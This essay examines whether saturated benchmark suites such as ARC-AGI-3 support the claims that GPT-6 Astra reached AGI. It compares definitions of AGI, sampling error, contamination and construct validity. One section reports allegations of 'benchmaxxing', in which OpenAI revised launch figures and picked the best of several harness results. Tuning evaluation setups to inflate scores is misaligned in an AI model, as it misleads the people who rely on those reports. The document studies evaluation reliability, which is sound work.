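# How reliable AGI claims are when benchmarks saturate, and what makes an evaluation suite hard to game

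## What a benchmark score is and what AGI has been taken to mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the whole range of mental work that people can, rather than one thing such as playing chess. Researchers have not agreed on a more exact definition. Most of the public evidence about how close AI has come to AGI is from benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which people use to compare models. Companies report several benchmarks together as an evaluation suite. When a new model reaches the top of the best-known benchmarks, some people announce that AGI is here, as they did in September 2026 after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. How far the scores support such an announcement depends on how a score is produced and on what the speaker means by AGI.

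### The parts of a score

A benchmark score depends on the model, the harness, the task items, the grader and the averaging rule. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), for example, describes a test made of small puzzle games.

The model is the trained network. In ARC-AGI-3 it receives a picture of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has to answer with a move, without being told the rules or the goal. The harness is the software that carries pictures and moves back and forth. It also controls how much of the earlier play the model can still see, and it may supply tools such as a code interpreter. The choice of harness can greatly affect the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with a harness that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserved its hidden reasoning between turns. The task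 items are the games, each with several levels. The grader is a program that counts moves; other benchmarks use an answer key, software tests, human judges or a second model.

Under the averaging rule, a model that needs $a$ moves to finish a level earns about $(h/a)^2$ for it, where $h$ is the number of moves a typical successful human tester needed. The level score is capped so that an unusually short solution cannot dominate. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the last contributes 5/15 of the score and the first 1/15. The final score is the mean over all games. A model that finishes every level in twice the human number of moves therefore scores 25%, while a rule that counted only finished levels would give it 100%.

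Items are also a sample. The designers could have written other ones, and the model might have done better or worse on those. For $n$ independent items, each simply right or wrong, and a share $s$ answered correctly, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

If a model gets 90% on a benchmark of 200 questions, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 200}$, or about 2.1 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 86% to 94%. Another model that gets 93% on a different 200 questions of the same kind may not be better. Halving the standard error would take 800 questions.

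The formula can mislead near the top of the scale. In November 2026 ARC Prize's *Results* page listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, which is roughly what people mean when they call a benchmark saturated. For a perfect score the formula gives an error of zero, which understates the uncertainty. ARC Prize tests such models on 55 hidden games, and a model that fails one such game in twenty would still pass all 55 about 6% of the time.

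Sampling error is only part of the uncertainty, and often the smaller part. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), points to badly designed tasks, models that give very different results when they repeat the same task, and construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. Adding more items of the same kind does not improve construct validity. If a model has memorised the answers to a reasoning test, the test measures memory, however many such items it contains.

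### Public and private test items

Developers train models on a large part of the internet, so published benchmark items can end up in the training data. The usual defence is a private test set, which the benchmark's makers keep from model developers and the public.

The ARC Prize Foundation divides its games into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. The Foundation uses another 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models over the internet, so these games pass through the model company's servers and could leak. It keeps the last 55 fully private for a competition and shares them with only a very few partners. The private games are also harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, so practicing on the public set helps less.

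On this view, a score on the public set is almost no evidence of general ability. To demonstrate this, the Foundation released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human play.

### Four definitions of AGI

**Learning as efficiently as a human.** François Chollet, who introduced the first ARC test in 2019, defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". This measure accounts for what the system already knew, how much experience it has had and how hard it is to generalize to the new tasks. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, therefore defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Measuring skill alone isn't enough because a developer with unlimited training data can "buy" it, and a high score then reflects how much preparation the developer did.

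The evidence that counts here is how well a system performs the first time it meets unfamiliar tasks, when nobody has prepared it for them. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives an example of the preparation the Foundation wants to exclude. On one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built by hand. On another game, it scored 0% either way. The Foundation reads this as a sign that the harness contained its builders' understanding of particular games, which did not transfer to others. The definition has stayed much the same since 2019, but the tests based on it have changed from static puzzles to interactive games. The paper calls the gap between AI and humans "definitionally a moving target", so a perfect score on any one version would not settle whether a system is AGI.

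**Doing most paid work better than people.** OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that does better than people at "most economically valuable work". Performance on puzzles is at best indirect evidence of this. Direct evidence would be records of jobs that AI systems have done across most of the economy, compared with people's results in the same jobs.

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) see two problems with this definition. Some aspects of intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value. The definition also seems to require deployment, so a law against using a system could keep it from counting as AGI, however capable it was. The second objection looks answerable, because one could ask whether a system would outperform people if employers were free to use it, though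 that is harder to measure.

OpenAI has not always defined AGI the same way. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", omitting the criteria of work and autonomy. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, repeats the company's mission to make AGI benefit everyone without defining the term.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of AGI levels that rates systems by how well they perform and across how many tasks. "Emerging" means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at least the 90th, and "Exceptional" at least the 99th. "Superhuman" means better than all humans. A general system's rating is the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In 2023, they rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI. They think "Competent AGI" is closest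 to what most earlier authors meant by AGI, and they place OpenAI's threshold two levels higher, at Exceptional.

"Levels of AGI" describes a possible AGI test but does not build it. The test would be a broad, "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks, including tasks that require learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. The paper does not specify what share of the tasks a system must pass, beyond suggesting that it would be very high. Finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot is enough to show that the system is *not* an AGI at a given level. Passing most of the benchmark, including new tasks, supports the conclusion that it is one only for practical purposes, since there may always be an untested task it would fail.

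Later work has changed the scheme. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) objected that it treats generality as a yes-or-no property and proposed five degrees of breadth instead, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports. The people AI is compared with have also changed. In the original, they are adults who have the skill in question. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also mostly from Google DeepMind, takes AGI to mean the median human level on most cognitive tasks and equates this with "Competent AGI". These bars are not equally high. For translating a contract into Japanese, the original sets a higher bar than the median adult does, because it leaves out the many adults who cannot do it at all.

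*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI as AGI if it matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It measures this using ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and speed. These come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of intelligence tests. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and a total of 100% means AGI.

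By this measure, GPT-4 scored 27% in 2023 and GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but 0% for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score does not measure economic value or directly predict automation.

Here too, the total depends on the averaging rule, which is the subject of *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025). Adding the ten scores lets strength in mathematics make up for a missing memory. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the scores' product, is zero for GPT-5 because one of its scores is zero. Burnell and colleagues avoid the issue by reporting each faculty separately instead of combining the scores. Their list of ten faculties includes attention and social cognition, and they want private tests for each, with humans tested under the same conditions. In their terms, a system that beats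 the median person on nine faculties but not on the tenth still has a significant cognitive weakness.

### The same results under different definitions

Suppose a model learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people need. Under Chollet's definition, this is direct evidence of general intelligence, though only in games. Under the OpenAI charter's definition, it is nearly irrelevant until someone shows that the ability carries over to paid work. Hendrycks and colleagues would count it mainly toward reasoning, one of their ten abilities, and Morris and colleagues would count it as one of very many kinds of task.

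Aguilera Briones (2026) ran a more systematic version of this exercise in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, testing the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed only under definitions that count task performance. It failed under the Levels scheme, the psychometric profile and Chollet's learning efficiency. The result was undetermined under the economic definition because there was too little evidence that AI had replaced labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exact pattern deserves little weight, but only a strange scoring would make all the verdicts agree.

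Public argument splits in the same way. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, written in 2026 before Astra came out, compares the models of the time with several prominent definitions and concludes that they met none of them. They could not, for instance, manage a project that lasts more than a couple of days. After Astra came out, the consultancy Forrester accepted the label in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* interviews Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who dates AGI to the first large language models because they were already general, if not yet very good. Joscha Bach, another researcher in the article, wants AGI to learn far more from far less reading. More test results would not settle their disagreement, because they disagree about what the results would have to show. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026)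 notes that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

### From a saturated suite to AGI

Someone who argues that a model has saturated the suite and is therefore an AGI relies on a chain of claims, any of which can be false even if all the earlier ones are true:

1. The scores are sound. The items and graders work, and the remaining distance to the ceiling is within the error.
2. The model earned the scores by doing the tasks, and did not recall leaked answers or exploit the grader.
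3. Doing these tasks takes the ability that the designers set out to measure.
4. The ability holds up on tasks outside the suite, with the harness, the money and the time that a real user would have.
5. The suite covers everything that a stated definition of AGI requires, at the human level which that definition sets. Nobody can check this until the speaker has said which definition is in use.

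## The AGI claims made for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations on September 3, 2026, and to paying customers over the following days. At a press briefing on September 3, reporters asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about AGI. He answered, "I think it might be about this model," and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

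### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman was vague about what he meant by AGI, which he called a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect, as it once had under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and that it was a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes the exchange from The New Stack and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reports that the company did not officially call Astra AGI and that Brockman offered "we're there" as his personal view.

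Brockman had been just as loose in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognize as AGI, but that it had not happened. He now thought that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". This is a forecast about what people will agree to call AGI, so no test score could confirm or refute it. Franzen (2026), in *Welcome to the AGI era*, set the claim beside the definition in OpenAI's charter, which is about economically valuable work, but Brockman isn't quoted as saying that Astra meets it.

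On September 8, Jensen Huang, the CEO of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted on X that "AGI has arrived". *AGI Has Arrived* (Kanchwala) reports that Huang cited the rapid progress of AI and the Nvidia hardware behind Astra. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) notes that OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, with 400,000 more on the way. It was Huang's second such declaration of the year. He based the first on the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Huang's commercial interest is a reason not to count the declaration as evidence in itself, though it doesn't make the claim false.

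The AGI Society checked both men's statements and found that neither included a definition, a test or a threshold, so anyone assessing the claims has to supply all three.

### The scores that OpenAI called saturated

In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI wrote more specifically that the model saturates three benchmarks: FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems; ARC-AGI-3; and ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. The post also reported many scores far below the ceiling. The table below includes GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model.

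| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Claude model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | 78.5% | 70% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | 7.8% | 30.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | – | 65.0% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 items | 39.0% | 5.5% | – |

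OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old vulnerabilities might have affected the ExploitBench results, so it built a second version using vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Astra's score fell from 100% to 39%, and Sol's from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit, so prior exposure may not explain the whole drop. Still, a reader who saw only the perfect score would badly overestimate how often Astra can exploit a vulnerability that is new to it.

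The ARC-AGI-3 row overstates the jump from Sol to Astra because Sol's 7.8% comes from a plainer harness than the Astra score listed there. On that plainer harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

### The edits to the launch figures

OpenAI changed some of these numbers during the first day. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of the post. OpenAI published it shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, withdrew it for reasons it said it could not disclose, and restored it later that afternoon. By 5:20 p.m., five results had changed. Astra's rate on an internal hallucination test had fallen from 4.2% to 2%, and Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%. On FrontierMath, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had dropped from 87.8% to 78% and Sol from 83% to 80.5%, while Astra stayed at 97.6%. Sol's score on the newer ExploitBench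 items had doubled to 11.5%, which OpenAI later traced to a reasoning level it does not sell.

Most of these changes did not last. The hallucination rates were back to their original values by the next evening, and the version of OpenAI's post that stayed online also has the original figures for Fable 5.1 and for Sol on the newer ExploitBench items.

An embargoed draft for journalists had also given Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, while the live post gave 99.99%. The draft and the post probably used different rows of the same table. ARC Prize published six results for the harness, one per level of reasoning effort, and the score was 98.6% at the highest level and 99.9% two levels below it. OpenAI reports the best score at any effort. Picking the best of six results raises a score a little, though here all six were above 96%.

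The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports the harshest reading of the edits. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two researchers at Stanford, describe it as "benchmaxxing", in which a company keeps changing the test setup and trying again until it gets a better score. They also found that the system card, OpenAI's description of its safety testing, doesn't give the number of items in the hallucination test.

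OpenAI told Forlini that results on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the harness (the software around the model) and the run, and that its fixes were meant to give the best estimate. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI considered the changes ordinary. He said scores routinely shift in the last hours before a release because the model version, the harness and the grading are all still changing. He suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published figure. OpenAI does this for its system card. For instance, the change log in *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that on September 22 the company corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, after finding a misconfiguration.

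The drop in Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score from 87.8% to 78% may amount to only four problems, since most of the published percentages fit a set of 41. A second run of the same model might well produce a difference of that size, even though it looks too big for "a few percentage points". The archived copies are therefore consistent with both Chen's account and the Stanford researchers' charge. Deciding between them would require knowing how many runs OpenAI made and how it chose among them. The AGI claim doesn't depend much on the answer, since Astra's own FrontierMath score never changed and ARC Prize, not OpenAI, ran the ARC-AGI-3 evaluation.

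### ARC-AGI-3 and its human baseline

Of the three saturated benchmarks, ARC-AGI-3 is the most relevant to general intelligence. ARC Prize built the ARC-AGI series to measure what it calls the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. The games come without instructions, so a player has to explore each one to learn how it works and what its goal is. They require only what ARC Prize calls core knowledge, so neither schooling nor language should help much.

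The foundon had about 500 members of the general public play the games, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. It paid each participant $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game completed. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, so it is harder to match than a typical member of the public's performance. The bonus may have made the baseline easier to match, because it rewarded people for finishing a game regardless of how many actions they took.

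In spring 2026, when the benchmark was new, frontier models scored below 1%. About half a year later Astra, on its best harness, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to finish games eventually but to need far more exploration than people, so that efficiency would still separate the two. It now reports something closer to an on-off pattern, in which a frontier model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it has understood how a game works.

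The foundation also read the notes Astra kept during play. The model used a shorthand of its own, somewhat like algebra, for the positions of objects, the controls that move them and the order of planned steps. One entry lists, in order, three changes to the lengths of two coloured mechanisms. The notes and the low action counts make it unlikely that Astra solved the games by trial and error.

Scores on the older tests in the series, which consist of static puzzles, were already near the ceiling before Astra. In OpenAI's table, Sol has 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, and Claude Fable 5 equals Astra's 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Sol got only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although its scores on the two older tests would have suggested in August 2026 that it was close to human level at abstract reasoning. Some of that gap is due to the harness, but it is still a reason to be cautious about the next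 saturated test.

Astra's case refutes the general prediction that AI would need more exploration than people in unfamiliar games, because one counterexample is enough. But a single case can't establish how often a model that saturates a test also has the broader ability people infer from it. Estimating that requires many models and many tests, including models that saturated a test and then did badly elsewhere.

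### Why ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI

ARC Prize called the result "a major milestone" and a step change, but said in the same post that it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. It had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, because the test is narrow. The games have a tightly bounded format, the same action always has the same effect, and every game has a fixed goal. Much of what people do has none of these features. The foundation also thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the plainer harness, where Astra fell well short. For its next benchmarks, it is considering how to test open-ended innovation and whether AI can improve itself.

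Mike Knoop, who co-founded the organization with Chollet, said "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web. Chollet reviewed the foundation's post before it came out. His own post gave Astra's score on the plainer harness as 66% instead of the published 62.7%, but the difference does not affect the argument.

The foundation's definition of AGI covers *any* skill a human can acquire, and Astra has matched human efficiency in one family of games. The foundation never said that those games covered every skill. This weakens the objection that it can always deny that AGI has been reached because it always has another benchmark in preparation.

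### Tests that people proposed before Astra existed

Tests from before a model's release have an advantage over tests picked afterwards, because nobody can have chosen them to fit the result. On September 10, the AGI Society published an assessment of Astra against a long list of such earlier tests. The list starts with Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation. It includes the coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and Nilsson's employment test, in which a machine must do the jobs that people are paid to do. More recent entries range from Atari games to autonomous driving.

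For much of the list, there was no Astra result to compare. The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which asks for a creation that the machine's designers can't account for. It noted that other proposed dimensions of general intelligence had not been directly evaluated on Astra. It also refused to credit Astra with other systems' work, such as the proof on the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI disclosed within days of the AGI claims. That proof came from a stronger internal model.

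The comparison includes ten tasks that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They range from following the plot of an unfamiliar film to making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. Marcus and Brundage said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus pointed to these criteria when Huang declared that AGI had arrived. Unlike the September claims, the criteria set a test that a system could fail. But a few of the tasks require a judgment of quality, so the two sides could still disagree about how many a system had passed.

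### Tests that Astra did not saturate

Astra's lower scores are mostly on tests that resemble work at a computer. OSWorld 2.0 measures how well a model operates ordinary software, and Astra got 72.6% with credit for partly finished tasks. It got 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work. If AGI means doing most paid work better than people, these scores matter more than how many games Astra can solve. On Artificial Analysis's index, which combines several benchmarks, Astra was level with the model it replaced.

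Low scores also need careful interpretation. The launch post gives no human results for these three tests, so a score of 41.4% could be above or below what an experienced office worker would get. Some tasks may also be faulty, in which case even a perfect worker would score below 100%. Astra more than doubled Sol's result on AutomationBench, so its score there is weak evidence that AI lacks the ability in principle.

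The contrast is starker on a task that gives no signal of success. In TASTE, a benchmark that Baig, Joren and Benton published in August 2026, a model chooses the better of two proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, scored below chance.

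With 92 pairs, the standard error near 50% is about five percentage points, so a score slightly under 50% doesn't show that a model judges worse than chance. TASTE also measures agreement with particular experts, and the 77% score suggests that even people often disagree with them. But GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. If that score reflected a general ability to make sense of unfamiliar problems, one would expect that ability to help at least a little in judging research proposals, and there is no sign that it did.

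Early users of GPT-6.2 Astra saw something similar, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026). The developer Theo Browne called it the worst release in OpenAI's history, and Matt Shumer, a former software CEO, found it basically unusable. Browne also praised its code reviews and its skill at operating a computer. Two people's first impressions are weak evidence, but they do come from using the model.

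### The case that AGI had already arrived

Well before Astra, some people had already claimed that AGI had arrived. *AGI is Here*, a February 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, made the claim for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. Its author listed four things he would have required of an AGI in 2018, before the first capable language models: that it can think, including in novel ways; that it can plan; that it can achieve goals, including ones it sets itself; and that it is flexible enough to "meaningfully attempt" most tasks that a human can. He considered the first three plainly met. On the fourth, he blamed most remaining failures on the harness, not the model. He called the result "minimum viable AGI", an AI just general enough for the label to be useful.

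In April, Brockman said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate about how far text models could go was over and that "it is going to go to AGI". By September, he also had an answer to the common objection that language models don't keep learning after training. He told Stratechery that whether memory sits in a network's weights or in a scratchpad where the model writes things down is a detail, and that what matters is whether the whole system learns from its user and adapts. He said scratchpads had worked far better than he would have thought reasonable.

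Astra's results make this case much stronger than it was in February. People who doubted that language models could cope with novelty built ARC-AGI-3 to test this, kept games hidden and tested hundreds of people. Within months, Astra, a general-purpose model, beat the human baseline. It also scored close to the ceiling on very hard mathematics. OpenAI says the settings it changed for ARC-AGI-3 were not specific to that benchmark. If someone had described such a system in 2018 without saying how it worked, many researchers would probably have called it AGI. On this view, people who refuse to call Astra AGI are asking not only for generality but also for reliability and human-level skill at everything, which no individual human has.

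Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers and benchmark creators suspect heavy prompt optimization explains the record scores better than general intelligence does. The low scores on computer work and the TASTE results give that suspicion some support, although they are equally consistent with a system that is general but uneven.

The February essay *AGI is Here* illustrates the difficulty. Within weeks of its publication, the best models of the time, including Opus 4.6, scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Either those models were not AGI, or a system can be AGI and still fail almost completely at games that ordinary people solve in ten minutes. Readers who commented on the essay disagreed on this point. One argued that "general" only means something in contrast to narrow AI, so a system is narrow if there is even one computer task that a typical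 person can do and it can't. Another compared reaching AGI to walking up a mountain into a cloud, where there is no exact point of entry and the useful question is when the hikers should rope themselves together.

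## What has to be true before a saturated suite supports an AGI claim

People who infer AGI from a saturated suite reason from an effect back to a possible cause, as doctors do when they diagnose a disease from a positive test. How far doctors can trust that diagnosis depends largely on how often healthy people also test positive.

### How often a system that is not an AGI would do as well

Suppose someone gives a new model a 20% chance of being an AGI, under some stated definition, before seeing any scores. Suppose also that an AGI would saturate the suite 95% of the time, and let $q$ be the chance that a system that is not an AGI would saturate it anyway. These numbers are illustrative. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model is an AGI, given that it saturated the suite, is

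$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.20}{0.95 \times 0.20 + q \times 0.80}$$

Suppose a reader thinks a model has a 20% chance of being AGI before seeing its scores, and that an AGI would have a 95% chance of saturating the suite. Let $q$ be the chance that a model that isn't AGI would also saturate it. If $q$ is 60%, seeing the suite saturated raises the reader's estimate from 20% to 28%. If $q$ is 5%, the same scores raise it to 83%. Arguing that any real AGI would ace these tests does little good, because with $q$ at 60%, raising the 95% to 100% only moves the 28% to 29%. With $q$ at 5%, a reader who started at 5% instead of 20% would end up at 50%. Two people can therefore read the same launch post and disagree without either making a mistake.

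*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) concludes that benchmarks are of no value for inferring general intelligence from correct answers, because a system can reach those answers in many other ways. The premise is right, but the conclusion is too strong. Other routes to a correct answer raise $q$, the rate at which systems without general intelligence get the same result, but the result is worthless as evidence only if $q$ is as high as the rate for an AGI.

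Nobody has measured $q$ for any well-known suite. Doing so would require a list of systems that saturated the suite and a separate way of telling which of them were not AGIs. The ARC-AGI series gives a hint that $q$ can be high, since models came close to the ceiling on its earlier tests and then did badly on the next one. This can happen when a test measures something narrower than its name suggests.

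### Construct validity and the sampling of tasks

In social science, a construct is a quantity that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the idea to the capabilities of AI models. Reasoning and general intelligence are both constructs.

Psychologists look for several kinds of evidence of construct validity. A test's tasks should cover all the important aspects of the construct (content validity), and its scores should predict later performance (predictive validity). The scores should also agree with those on other tests of the same construct (convergent validity) and agree less with those on tests of different constructs (discriminant validity). A mathematics benchmark that ranks models just as a vocabulary test does may be measuring little more than how big or recent each model is.

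For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. When two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate. The review shows that one shouldn't assume a benchmark is sound, though it stops at 2024 and can't show whether any particular benchmark from 2026 is.

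The usual standard error assumes that a benchmark's items are a random sample from a known population of tasks. Only 7% of the benchmarks in the review relied on random sampling alone, while 12% relied entirely on datasets that were easy to get. Bean and colleagues use AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator, to show the harm that relying on convenient datasets can do. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

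An AGI claim has to generalise from the test items to all tasks of that kind, and then from those tasks to everything in the definition of AGI. Random sampling can justify the first step but not the second, because nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks to sample from. Somebody has to choose the tasks, and Aguilera Briones objects that this is often the party making the claim, who can engineer the verdict by curating the benchmark. The objection only partly applies to GPT-6 Astra, because outsiders built and ran ARC-AGI-3, though OpenAI chose which results to highlight. Aguilera Briones adds that this kind of selection doesn't make the results false.

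### Benchmark scores and ability with novelty

In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, with Mikhail Belkin and Leon Bergen, argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the four had confused benchmark performance with the ability to cope with novelty.

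Their argument starts from the original meaning of AGI: robust competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. A benchmark isolates a narrow skill and removes the context in which people would use it, so a model can score well by recognising patterns and then fail when conditions change a little. As more money depends on scores, developers train more on the benchmarks themselves or on synthetic data that resembles them. Finally, the same output can come from very different processes. In a classic experiment, psychologists trained pigeons to distinguish photographs that contained people from those that didn't. The birds could then sort pictures they had never seen, but few would conclude that pigeons can reason abstractly. In a more recent study that the three cite, language models often agreed with people about how reliable a news source was, but gave confident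 verdicts on thin evidence where people withheld judgment.

The pigeons are a useful warning about private test sets, which contain new items of a familiar kind. Other parts of the argument have not held up well. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that language models struggle with long chains of reasoning and that their solutions to open mathematical problems mostly recombine known techniques. After Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, it is hard to maintain that language models can't cope with novelty at all. The argument still supports a weaker claim, that a score demonstrates ability only with the kind of novelty the test contains.

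Chen and his co-authors answer the demand for something better than behaviour by pointing out that people judge one another's intelligence without looking inside anyone's head. "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates," they write in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Erika Johnson of the University of California reports that they propose a cascade of evidence with three levels, which are ordinary conversation, then olympiad medals and PhD-level problems, and finally revolutionary discoveries, which few humans ever make. They think that the best models have already passed the first two. Their reply succeeds against anyone who wants proof, because a test can be useful without being conclusive. A medical exam is useful even though passing it doesn't prove that a doctor can treat every patient.

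The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on the Daily Nous post, explained why the comparison with people is still unequal. In principle, a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers without any intelligence. An examiner who knows that the answers came from a human brain, with no phone at hand, can rule out such explanations. Maudlin compared this to a shopper judging whether an apple grew on a tree. A quick look is normally enough, but not if the shopper knows that many people have been working hard to make convincing fakes.

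The $q$ in the example above is low for human test-takers, because experience shows that people who can do one thing well can usually do certain others. We can't simply assume the same of a system trained on far more text than a person could read. *AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026) goes further and argues that the known mechanism by which a language model generates text is enough to explain its behaviour. That seems too strong. Brains have mechanisms too, and a complete account of them would not show that people lack intelligence. Whether a model's abilities go together as a person's do is partly an empirical question, and several groups have studied it.

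### The general factor in model scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, *g*, the single dimension that accounts for the most variation in scores. In people it typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation, and it predicts education and job performance.

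The same analysis gives a stronger factor for language models. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a single factor that explained 66% of the variance across 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the figure at 75% for 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts it at 90% for 19 models and five benchmarks. An early exception is *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), which found three factors, roughly corresponding to comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next word.

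Part of the correlation arises because models improve over time. A model from 2025 beats one from 2022 at nearly everything, so scores on any two benchmarks that cover both years will tend to correlate. When Krakauer removed the trend by release date, the share of variance explained by the factor fell from 90% to 77%, which is still large. The factor may also be getting weaker. It explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, on four benchmarks, and 64% among four models from late 2024 onward, when developers had begun to train models specifically for reasoning. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a decline.

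The general factor helps the AGI claim because, if abilities rise together, a high score on the tested tasks is some evidence about untested tasks of similar kinds. But it also means that the tests largely measure the same thing.

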